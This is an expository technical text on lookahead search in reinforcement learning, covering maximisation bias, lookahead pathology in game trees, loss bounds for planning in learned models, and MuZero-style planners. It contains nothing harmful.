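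Later engines use learned evaluators with different kinds of search. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design, with a large network and a selective tree. Stockfish keeps an alpha-beta search and scores its leaves with a network small enough to evaluate millions of positions per second. DeepMind's MuZero learns the simulator as well as the evaluator.

In robotics and control, the learned value is the terminal cost of a receding-horizon controller, which lets the controller plan over a short horizon without ignoring what comes later. Control theorists have also begun to apply their methods to games. According to the course page *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, the new edition of its textbook covers the use of model predictive control in computer chess.

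*TD-M(PC)²* is one of the planners that learn both the values and the model they search in. Its performance bound adds the errors from the model, the imperfect search and the values at the leaves. Only the value error is multiplied by γ^d, so a longer search horizon d reduces that term, while the model's errors accumulate with each step.

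## Why deeper search can give a worse policy

Even with an exact simulator, deeper search often gives a worse policy, although the bound on the policy's loss shrinks with every extra step. The walker with leaves scored at 0 did worse at d = 2 than at d = 1, and trained leaf estimates don't remove the problem.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so a planner that takes the larger one values its position at 0.5 on average. With four actions the average is 0.875, and with eight it is about 0.99. This effect is called maximisation bias, or the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

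If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors averages roughly σ√(2 ln n) when n is large. A tree with A actions and depth d has $A^d$ leaves, which gives

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,d\,\ln A}$$

(The formula runs high for small trees. For 16 leaves it gives 2.35σ, and the true figure is 1.77σ.)

A bias shared by all branches usually doesn't change how the planner ranks actions, so deeper search does harm when some branches have larger errors than others. Suppose every leaf behind one action is worth 1 and is estimated exactly, while every leaf behind the other is worth 0 but is estimated at +2 or −2 at random. The planner picks the bad action if any leaf behind it is estimated at +2. If each extra level of search doubles the number of those leaves, the planner picks the bad action 50 per cent of the time with one leaf, 75 per cent with two,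 94 per cent with four and 99.6 per cent with eight.

The same thing can happen in the walk without a time limit, at γ = 0.9. Suppose the walker starts at position 3 and the value estimates are exact except at position 1, which is valued at 12 instead of 7.29. At d = 1 the search compares positions 2 and 4, whose values are correct, so the walker goes right twice and collects the 10. At d = 2 the search reaches position 1 and scores it at 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, more than the 9 for going right, so the walker steps left to position 2. From there the search picks the move back to position 3, and the walker alternates between the two positions forever. A walker that always went right from position 3 during training would never have visited position 1, so nothing would have corrected the estimate.

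### Tree search on trained Atari agents

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, tested tree search on published Rainbow agents. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, and these agents had trained on 50 million frames and played at a superhuman level. A Rainbow agent normally plays the action its network scores highest, without looking ahead. Hallak and colleagues added an exhaustive search that used the agent's own network to score the leaves and an Atari emulator to compute exact future states and rewards.

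Game scores often fell, in some games to the level of random play. The drop was largest at d = 1, and Frostbite was the worst affected game. In one Breakout frame, the ball is falling and the agent should move left, as its network recommends. After one step of search, the state reached by moving left has the lowest score of the four, so the planner moves right. That low score is reasonable because the agent is about to lose, but the other three are too high because the trained agent had almost never visited those states.

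Two measurements support this explanation. The Bellman error of an action is the gap between the network's direct estimate and the estimate obtained by taking one real step and applying the network again. Over 200 episodes, this error was about 1.5 times as large for the actions the agent rejected as for those it chose in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. Hallak and colleagues also found that the original agent and its d = 1 search picked the same action in only 18 per cent of Breakout states and 1.96 per cent of Frostbite states. Random choice would have matched the agent more often, in 25 per cent of states with Breakout's four actions and 5.6 per cent with Frostbite's eighteen, so the search was tending to avoid the action the agent had learned to choose.

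Their analysis assumes normal errors, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ at leaves behind the agent's own action and a larger $\sigma_e$ at all the others. It also assumes that rewards and true values depend only on whether the first move was the agent's own. The other actions then have an unfair advantage of about

$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d}-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right)-\frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}\right]$$

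The bracket grows like √(d ln A), and γ^d damps it. With four actions, $\sigma_o$ = 1 and $\sigma_e$ = 2, the advantage is:

| Search horizon d | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 0.1 |

The damping eventually outweighs the growth in the advantage, but this can take many steps. The product √d · γ^d peaks at about 5 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99, the usual discount for Atari agents. Hallak and colleagues searched at most four steps deep, where the advantage is still growing. They present their analysis as explaining why d = 1 did worst, but the damping can't be the reason. Deeper searches probably recovered because they collected more real rewards, which the second assumption leaves out.

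The remedy is to subtract the advantage from every branch that doesn't begin with the agent's own action. If the assumptions hold, the agent's action then has the higher expected score exactly when it is truly better than the rest. The planner doesn't know $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_e$, so it estimates them from the Bellman errors at the root, $\delta_o$ for the agent's action and the average $\delta_e$ for the others. The search has already computed what it needs for these. The penalty is γ^d times

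$$\sqrt{\ln A}\,\left(\delta_e\sqrt{d}-\delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\right)-\frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt{8}}$$

With Breakout's error ratio ($\delta_o$ = 1, $\delta_e$ = 1.5), four actions, d = 2 and γ = 0.99, the planner plays another action only if it leads by at least 1.12.

With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth in every game tested. The corrected search beat the original agent at d = 1, often more than doubled its score at d = 4, and reached about five times its score in BeamRider. The uncorrected search did as well only in Asteroids. Hallak and colleagues also tried several constant multipliers for the penalty. This tuning slightly favors the corrected search, since a very large multiplier would make the planner copy the original agent almost everywhere, and a tuned search could then hardly do worse than the agent, but it doesn't explain the doubled scores.

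### Searching a whole layer at once

Even four steps are expensive in Frostbite, where 18 actions give 104,976 leaves. Instead of following one branch at a time, Hallak and colleagues wrote a breadth-first search for a graphics processor, called Batch-BFS, which handles each layer in one operation:

1. Copy every state in the current layer A times, once for each action.
2. Step all the copies together and add the discounted rewards to a running total for each branch.
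3. Repeat until depth d, then have the network score all the leaves as one batch.
4. Find the leaf with the highest total, and divide its position in the list by $A^{d-1}$, rounding down, to get the first action.

With four actions and d = 3, for example, the 64 leaves are numbered 0 to 63. If leaf 37 has the highest value, 37/16 rounds down to 2, so the path to that leaf starts with action 2, counting from 0. The method cut the running time by a factor of about 100. Small layers run faster on a CPU, so the program starts there and switches to the GPU at the depth where the GPU becomes faster.

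The speed also made it practical to train with search. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents from scratch, choosing every action with an uncorrected tree search. The correction isn't needed here because the agent learns from the states its search visits. Every run lasted two days on the same hardware, which was enough for about 30 million frames without search but one million at depth 4.

| Agent | Asteroids | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Video Pinball |
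|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, d = 1 | 2,093 | 385 | 1,644 | 675 | 229,129 |
| Search, d = 2 | 2,613 | 581 | 2,923 | 1,602 | 244,052 |
| Search, d = 3 | 4,794 | 420 | 3,498 | 2,132 | 442,347 |
| Search, d = 4 | 17,929 | 620 | 4,021 | 2,550 | 345,742 |
| DQN | 1,664 | 377 | 2,398 | 1,132 | 163,720 |
| Rainbow | 1,594 | 327 | 3,600 | 2,162 | 641,235 |

The searching agents beat Rainbow in four of the five games, though Rainbow and DQN had no simulator. Deeper search usually scored higher, with exceptions in Breakout and Video Pinball. These runs also tested the advice of Efroni and colleagues to train on the values the search computes. Doing so raised the score in 7 of 15 comparisons, including all three in Space Invaders, so the theorem's advantage doesn't carry over reliably to large networks.

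### Are the errors really larger in unfamiliar states?

Later studies also find that search exploits errors in the values, but they differ on where those errors are. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, studied the draft in Heroes of the Storm, where two teams of five take turns banning and picking heroes before a match. They trained a network on 1.94 million logged drafts to predict the winner, then ran Monte Carlo tree search using its predictions. Of the teams the search picked, 63 per cent included a trio of heroes that had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5 per cent of human teams.

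The network's predictions were no worse for rare teams than for common ones. Segan and colleagues checked them against 260,539 later games and found that the actual benefit of combining particular heroes was 0.92 of the predicted benefit for rare teams and 0.87 for common ones. The clearest error was in the tenth of teams whose combinations the network rated highest, which won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted. This is maximisation bias, and scarce data doesn't explain it, because the shortfall was about the same for rare and common teams.

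In simulated worlds where every team's true value was known, errors in the network lowered the search's win probability by 1.6 points. Forbidding rare combinations lowered it more, by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings, because the rule also removed good teams. Training the search under the same rule reduced the drop from 2.6 points to 1.1.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The drafting search stayed near the edge of the data, and only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that no human team had used. Human players also try far more alternatives than a single agent that has settled on its policy. All the real games involve teams that people chose, so they don't show how wrong the network is on teams that only a search would pick.

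Deeper search can also worsen the policy when planners search inside a learned model, for a further reason. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the same three-step search to two similar agents. It helped TD-MPC2 and hurt MR.Q, although their models were about equally accurate. They attribute the harm to a mismatch in training. The agent collects data by searching, but the value function learns the values of a separate policy network that doesn't search, so training uses its estimates for actions that the data hardly cover. An agent that overestimates an action's value usually tries the action and corrects the estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* points out that this correction can fail here, because the planner may never visit the poor regions where the policy network tends to go.

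Chang and colleagues respond by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate. With this change, search improved on the leading methods across more than 50 tasks, using the same settings throughout. Segan and colleagues tried a similar idea in drafting, scoring leaves with the average of 20 networks minus one or two standard deviations. This penalty can help only where the networks disagree, and it hardly changed the search.

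Deeper search can also give a worse policy when both the model and the values are perfect, if the planner samples action sequences instead of trying them all. Chang and colleagues use a chain in which one of ten actions moves forward and the rest lead to a dead end. A thousand random sequences of three steps include the right one with probability 0.63. For ten steps the probability is about one in ten million, so every sampled sequence will almost certainly look worthless. Acting on the perfect values without search would be right every time.

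### Lookahead pathology in games

Around 1980, Beal and Nau independently found two-player games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, an effect now called lookahead pathology. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) describes an infinite class of such games, in which searching deeper makes the choice "more and more random".

The best-known example is a game that Judea Pearl invented to measure the efficiency of search. Each cell of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one cell is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. A natural evaluation counts the 1s on the remaining board, and it becomes much more accurate as the game nears its end.

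Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a search finds the winning move when one of two moves wins and the other loses. He then changed only how the board is filled, so that neighbouring positions have similar strength. To do this, he gave every move in the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random and put a 1 in a cell if the moves leading to it had a positive sum. With 14 moves left to play, the results were:

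| Search horizon d | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a search that stops two moves before the end chooses moves no better than chance, and a search one move deeper chooses perfectly.

A calculation in Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, shows how the errors build up. Suppose an evaluation names the wrong winner with probability e, independently at each position, and the player to move has two moves. If both moves win, a one-step search errs only when both evaluations are wrong, with probability e². If one wins and one loses, it errs with probability e(1 − e). If both lose, one false "win" is enough to mislead it:

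$$1-(1-e)^2$$

For e = 0.1, the three error rates are 1, 9 and 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for evaluating the position without searching. The 19 per cent case is maximisation bias with only two possible values, and with ten losing moves the error rate would be 65 per cent. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both sides can win should contain positions where searching raises the error. Their modified minimax tracks an estimated error for each value and stops searching where more depth would raise the error. It beat ordinary minimax at every depth in one version of the African board game Kalah.

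In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) compared the proposed causes in simulations and real games. They concluded that pathology is more likely when nearby positions differ a lot in value, when the evaluation is coarse, with few distinct values, and when there are many moves per position, since each move is another chance for a false win. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions in the chess endgames tested were pathological, as were 19.7 per cent of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. Kalah showed the effect throughout the game if players had enough moves to choose from. Luštrek and Bulitko call pathology a practical problem in pathfinding, which also has no opponent.

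Chess as a whole is not pathological, probably because its positions change gradually. It may also help that some lines of play end early. In Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first appeared in 1985), a program played worse as it searched deeper when its evaluation detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected them at various levels.

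Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions when it simulates more lines. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* uses artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. The paper tests UCT on 500 games per setting, with 10 to 100,000 simulated lines per decision. At a critical rate of 1, decisions got worse with more lines for every number of available moves, evaluation method and amount of exploration tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many available moves and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it hardly happened at all.

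Deeper search can give a worse policy even if the evaluation is correct at every position. UCT averages the results below each move, and the averages for a good and a bad move become more similar with depth. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the position just after the good move is a win and the one after the bad move is a loss. One level further down, 100 per cent of the positions below the good move are wins, against 50 per cent below the bad one. The next two levels give 50 against 25 per cent, then 75 against 62.5, so the gap halves at every level. Heavy exploration spreads the search evenly over the tree, and most of the tree lies in the deep levels, where the gap is small. More exploration is the usual advice when UCT misses a hidden reward, but here it causes the failure.

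The games are artificial, but high critical rates also occur in chess. The same study used 20-ply searches by the chess engine Stockfish to approximate the true values of positions, and found that 40 to 50 per cent of sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9. It did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess.

### What the loss bound leaves open

None of this contradicts the bound of 2γ^dε/(1−γ) on the lookahead policy's loss. The bound is a worst case, and ε is the largest error at any state, including states the trained agent never visits. The actual loss can rise with depth as long as it stays within the bound. For the walker that starts at position 3, ε is 4.71, and the bound falls from 84.8 at d = 1 to 76.3 at d = 2, while the actual loss rises from 0 to 9.

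The bound also compares the searching policy with an optimal one, whereas Hallak and colleagues compared it with the agent's own policy. The agent's policy could be far better than ε suggests, because its estimates were most accurate in the states it visited. At γ = 0.99, going from d = 1 to d = 4 lowers the bound by only 3 per cent, far too little to rule out the drops in score they saw. Undiscounted games such as Pearl's have no discount to shrink evaluation errors, so an evaluation that is wrong about who is winning can do as much harm ten moves down as one move down.

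Deeper search does help when the estimates are good enough in the positions it reaches. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares AlphaZero's value network with a more accurate one trained by approximate value iteration. With no policy network to guide the search, both played better as minimax search deepened, and the more accurate one stayed markedly stronger. It is hard to tell in advance whether a given evaluator is good enough, and *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* recommends plotting decision quality against search effort in the intended application before relying on a larger search budget.

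## Searching inside a learned model

A robot or an unfamiliar video game often comes without a simulator that a planner can copy and restart. The planner can instead learn a model from recorded experience and search inside it. The algorithm stays the same, except that it calls the learned model instead of the simulator to predict the next state and reward. A deeper search in an exact simulator replaces estimates with true rewards, but in a learned model the rewards are estimates too, and each step relies on all the predictions before it.

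### How errors build up along a path

Take the version of the walk in which every move slips with probability 0.2 and goes the opposite way. Suppose the planner doesn't know about the slips, tries each of the eight combinations of position and action once, and records what happens. About one time in six, it sees no slip at all. Its model then treats every move as certain. For a walker that keeps moving right from position 2, the predictions compare with the truth as follows:

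| Moves | Predicted position | True chance of being there | Chance of being elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.512 | 0.488 |

A learned model's prediction error can grow with each simulated step, which is known as compounding error. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability on each step, it misplaces at most a share tε after t steps.

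With four steps remaining, a search inside this model gives the start a value of 10, while the best policy earns 5.98 on average. The walker that follows the model still earns 5.85. It searches again after every move from wherever it has landed, so the errors in one plan don't carry over to the next. Only one of the model's mistakes reduces the walker's average earnings. At position 1 with three steps left, both directions have a value of 3 in the model, so the tie rule sends the walker right, which is actually worth 2.14, when left is worth 2.78.

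Model errors do more harm when they favour one action over another. A search picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick plans whose return the model overestimates, just as it tends to pick leaves whose value is overestimated.

### A loss bound with model error

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* bounds the loss of a planner that searches a learned model and scores its leaves with a learned value function. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, that leaf values lie between 0 and $V_{max}$, and that the planner knows the reward function. Three errors enter the bound:

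- $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action (0.2 in the walk above).
- $\varepsilon_v$ is the largest error in the leaf values.
- $\varepsilon_p$ is the gap between the plan the search finds and the best plan inside the model.

For a planner that searches again after every move, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_m\left(R_{max}\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} t\,\gamma^t + d\,\gamma^d\,V_{max}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^d \varepsilon_v\right]$$

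The published formula has $1-\gamma^d$ in place of $1-\gamma$ because its proof leaves out replanning. The earlier argument for an exact simulator still works with the extra terms and gives the version above.

The model term arises because the model's errors accumulate with each step. After t steps, its distribution over states is off by at most $t\varepsilon_m$, so its prediction of the next reward is off by at most $t\varepsilon_m R_{max}$ before discounting. The leaf value comes after d steps, so model error changes it by at most $d\varepsilon_m V_{max}$.

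More depth shrinks the value term and enlarges the model term. Suppose a game pays at most 1 in total, so that $R_{max}$ and $V_{max}$ are both 1. With γ = 0.9, $\varepsilon_m$ = 0.01, $\varepsilon_v$ = 0.5 and a perfect search, a single decision can lose at most:

| Search horizon d | From model error | From value error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
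| 5 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 0.12 | 1.26 |

The total is smallest at d = 5. The best depth rises to 55 if the model is ten times as accurate and falls to 1 if it is one-fifth as accurate.

The bound isn't always lowest at an intermediate depth. If leaf values can be as large as $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the model term simplifies, and the total either always falls or always rises as depth increases. At γ = 0.9 and $R_{max}$ = 1, it falls if $\varepsilon_v$ exceeds $90\varepsilon_m$. An intermediate depth can still be best in that case, because $\varepsilon_p$ tends to grow with depth when the planner only samples action sequences.

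The paper's experiments combine a learned model with a value function that a standard learning algorithm trains separately. On simulated robots, the combination learned from much less experience than the standard algorithm did alone. A planner with the same search horizon but no leaf values did poorly. On fixed data sets, where the agent can't collect more experience, adding search at test time raised scores by 16 per cent on average for one learning method and 29 per cent for another. The gains ranged from about 1 per cent for a simulated cheetah to 76 per cent for a hopping robot.

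The separate training caused the same mismatch between planner and policy network that Chang and colleagues blamed in 2026 for search making an agent worse. The 2020 paper calls this mismatch actor divergence. To reduce it, the planner starts its search from action sequences that the policy network proposes, mixed with the previous plan shifted by one step. It then adjusts these proposals toward higher-scoring sequences for only a few rounds, so the final plan can't move far from the policy network. Without this restriction, the agent learned poorly on a simulated walking robot.

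A learned model also lets engineers add constraints after training. In driving and navigation tasks, one planner used several trained models and rejected any plan that broke a safety limit in the most pessimistic of them.

### Less data, shorter horizons

A model estimated from little data calls for a shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound in 2015 that makes this precise. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from n observations of each state and action, and plans with a discount factor $\gamma_p$ that may be smaller than the γ used to judge the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

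$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

The left-hand term is the loss from shallow planning with an exact model, and it vanishes when $\gamma_p = \gamma$. The right-hand term is the loss from using an estimated model, which shrinks with more data and grows with $\gamma_p$.

Π is the set of policies that would be optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities, given the rewards. At $\gamma_p$ = 0 the planner takes the largest immediate reward in every state. If there are no ties, Π then contains only one policy, and bad data can't change the planner's choice. Π never shrinks as $\gamma_p$ rises, and it eventually includes at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies. For ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting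 in statistics, where a flexible model fits the quirks of a small sample.

The bound is too loose to be useful numerically. With ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 observations of each state-action pair, it never falls much below 98, while the largest possible return is 100.

Experiments support its shape. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to five states. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 episodes, with ten random moves per episode. They then planned with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss at γ = 0.99.

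The loss was a U-shaped function of $\gamma_p$. Planning too myopically reduced reward, and so did planning with the true discount factor. The best $\gamma_p$ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. Random problems favour short horizons, as they did in the tests by Lefebvre and Durand, so these values are weak evidence about other problems.

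The best $\gamma_p$ isn't known in advance, but a planner can choose it by cross-validation. It estimates one model from two thirds of the data, plans with each candidate $\gamma_p$, and evaluates the resulting policies in a second model estimated from the remaining third. Repeated over all three splits of the data, this procedure came close to the best fixed $\gamma_p$ at every sample size.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with actual search depth, using UCT on a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The simulator was exact, so the errors came only from the limited number of simulated episodes. UCT earned the most reward at an intermediate depth with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 episodes per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of episodes.

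### MuZero

The loop that trained AlphaZero relies on the rules of the game at every node of the search tree. In 2019, DeepMind replaced the rules with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the resulting program, MuZero, which consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network turns the recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
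- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value and a probability for each action, like AlphaZero's network.

MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, but not the next screen or board. Its hidden states only have to support correct predictions of those three quantities, a property called value equivalence. With one step left in the walk, no reward can be reached from position 2 or 3, so a value-equivalent model could give both positions the same hidden state.

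Training uses stretches of recorded play. The representation network encodes the observation at time t, and the dynamics network then processes the next five actions that the agent really took, one after another. At the start and after each action, the program compares the three predictions with the record. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + \ell_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k}, p_k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

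r, v and p are the predicted reward, value and move probabilities k steps ahead, and each ℓ measures the size of an error. The target u is the reward received, and π is the share of visits each move got in the search at that time. The target z is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the value that a later search computed. Training passes the error back through all five steps and all three networks, so the model learns to stay accurate when applied repeatedly.

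To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current observation and runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which every node is a hidden state. The score of a simulated line is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards along it and the predicted value at its end. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales the average values in the selection rule using the smallest and largest values found in the tree so far.

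MuZero checks move legality only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give illegal moves low probability. It also doesn't check during the search whether the game has ended, so a simulated line can continue past the end. During training, MuZero treats a finished game as a state that never changes, and the network learns to predict this.

With 800 simulated lines per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, without knowing the rules. With 50 lines per move, it set a record on the 57 standard Atari games and beat the previous best program in 42 of them.

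Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Go program with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and it still played as well as a program with the true rules when both searched for 10 seconds. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulated lines and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari. Choosing moves from the network's probabilities without any search also worked well in Atari.

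Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that an agent with a general model of its environment can take on a new task by changing the reward and keeping the model. But MuZero's model may not allow this, because its hidden states may leave out anything that didn't affect the original reward.

### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves while collecting data, and to choose moves at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: three Atari-style games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated control problems. They scaled scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100 per cent.

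| Variant | Training targets from | Moves in training from | Moves in testing from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | one-step lookahead | network | network | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | network | network | 68.5% |
| Data | one-step lookahead | search | network | 66.7% |
| Learn and data | full search | search | network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | search | search | 100% |

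Better targets and better data each add about 20 points, and together they add 44, so search matters mostly during training. Sokoban, Go and the running cheetah gained more from the targets, while the other five tasks gained more from the data.

Searching at test time added about 10 points, mostly from two tasks, Go and a swinging double pendulum called Acrobot. With 625 simulated lines per move, well above the 10 to 50 used in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that compounding model errors caused the drop. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator removed the drop but raised the median by only about 2 points, so a better model would have helped little.

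Tree depth mattered surprisingly little in training. A search limited to two steps performed reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot but hurt in Minipacman, a simplified maze game. These tasks are mostly deterministic and have little hidden information, so the results reflect the benchmarks more than planning in general. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular tasks may not test sophisticated reasoning.

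Two further experiments show how much the search depends on the network's other outputs. When the researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the move probabilities, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. The values were unreliable for moves that the trained agent seldom made, as Hallak and colleagues also found with Rainbow. In the other experiment, agents trained on a few Minipacman mazes played in new ones. Search with the true simulator helped somewhat, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

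### Where the model can be trusted

MuZero learns its model from its own play, so the model may be wrong about moves MuZero rarely makes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this in three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they fed the model a sequence of actions and compared its predicted rewards with those the actions actually produced.

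MuZero's training aims for a model that predicts returns correctly over action sequences of any length. The learned model fell short of this even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy, which produced the model's data. Its predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got worse as the sequences grew longer.

The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole task and four for the other tasks, and ranked them by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. Models saved early in training were also poor at predicting the returns of the same agent's later, better policies, although this was less clear in Breakout. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model predicts its returns inaccurately.

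To test planning, He and colleagues ran the search with the learned model and with the true one, both with and without the policy prior, the network's move probabilities that steer the search. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and in Breakout. With the prior, it improved on the network's own moves for the pole and the spacecraft, but by much less than search in the true model did. In Breakout, it never beat the network's own moves.

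In AlphaZero, the prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search among sequences that resemble the training data, where the model is accurate. In the pole task, simulated sequences guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual moves and had smaller prediction errors. Restricting the robot planner to proposals from its policy network works in a similar way.

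These tests demand more of the model than MuZero normally does. MuZero stops at the leaf and uses a predicted value, but He et al. replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. For the spacecraft, these playouts ran up to 128 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only ten. The results are also compatible with MuZero's success in Go, since the Go program always searched with its prior.

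### Planners since 2025

More recent planners keep MuZero's design but change what one search step represents. Oh still lists long-horizon planning among the open problems for learned models. One approach is to predict the result of several moves in one call, so that a long plan needs fewer calls. If each call is right with probability 0.99, a plan of 30 single moves is entirely right 74 per cent of the time. Four calls covering the same 30 moves would all be right 96 per cent of the time, if predicting several moves at once were no harder than predicting one.

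*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a network to MuZero that proposes one multi-move sequence at each state, so the tree gains at most one extra branch per state. The sequence continues as long as the probability that the agent would make all its moves stays above one half. If each move has probability 0.8, the sequence stops after three moves, which have a joint probability of 0.512, because a fourth would lower it to 0.41. The search can take a single move or the whole sequence, and the dynamics network predicts the combined result of the sequence in one call.

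In a test on 26 Atari games, the mean score was 923 per cent of human level without sequences, 1,054 per cent with sequences of up to three moves and 1,026 per cent with up to six. The median rose from 328 to 392 per cent with up to three moves, but only to 330 per cent with up to six. The median is the better guide because two games, James Bond and Up'n Down, account for about two thirds of the gain in the mean with up to three moves. Scores improved in 20 games with up to three moves and in 17 with up to six.

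The search looked further ahead, with the average depth of the tree rising from 14.5 moves to 20.7 and then 24.9. But longer sequences sometimes lowered the score, which in Bank Heist fell from 1,098 to 950 and then 907. Huang and colleagues think the dynamics network does poorly in games where many different sequences are useful, because it has to learn the result of each. About three quarters of the sequences the agent used repeated a single action.

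Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, study problems in which decisions take varying amounts of time, such as choosing whom to inform in a social network so that news spreads widely, or planning several days of visits on a limited travel budget. Their planner searches over a small set of learned subgoals. For each one, the model predicts in a single call the state after the subgoal ends and the total reward collected on the way. A separate network sets how much of the budget to spend on the chosen subgoal, and a low-level policy carries it out.

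The model is trained so that a single low-level step moves the hidden state only slightly, and subgoals that took longer in the recorded data move it further. It doesn't predict how long a subgoal will take. As an approximation, the search discounts once per subgoal, however long it lasts.

On graphs of 500 nodes, the planner with the largest budget scored 324 on the influence task and 31.6 on the travel task. A version that chose subgoals without a model or search scored 307 and 15.9, so planning doubled the travel score and raised the influence score by about 5 per cent. A simple hand-written rule scored 314 on the influence task. Removing only the training terms that link distance to duration gave scores of 315 for influence and 22.8 for travel. Wang and colleagues also report that the trained system stays strong with little or no search at decision time, which fits the finding that MuZero's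 search matters mostly during training.

Experiments by Chang and colleagues in 2026 suggest that in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor forces, value estimates now limit planners more than the learned models do.

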